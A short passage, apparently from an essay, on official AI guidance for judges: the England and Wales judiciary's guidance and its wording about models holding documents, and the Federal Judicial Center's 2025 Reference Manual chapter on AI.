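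Judges have also begun to get official teaching material. The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. The first version warned that a chatbot's answer is the most likely combination of words and may be wrong, which is useful to a judge tempted to use one for legal research. It added that the prediction relies on "the documents and data that it holds as source information", which again describes the model as a store of documents. Such guidance is mainly about how judges should use AI, so loose wording does little harm until a judge has to decide what a model contains.

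The Federal Judicial Center, which trains American federal judges, published a fourth edition of its *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* at the end of 2025, with a new chapter on AI. Judges consult the manual when they assess expert testimony, so it could help them question both sides' accounts of training. The third edition came out in 2011, so if the next revision takes as long, judges will still be using the 2025 account of AI in 2039.
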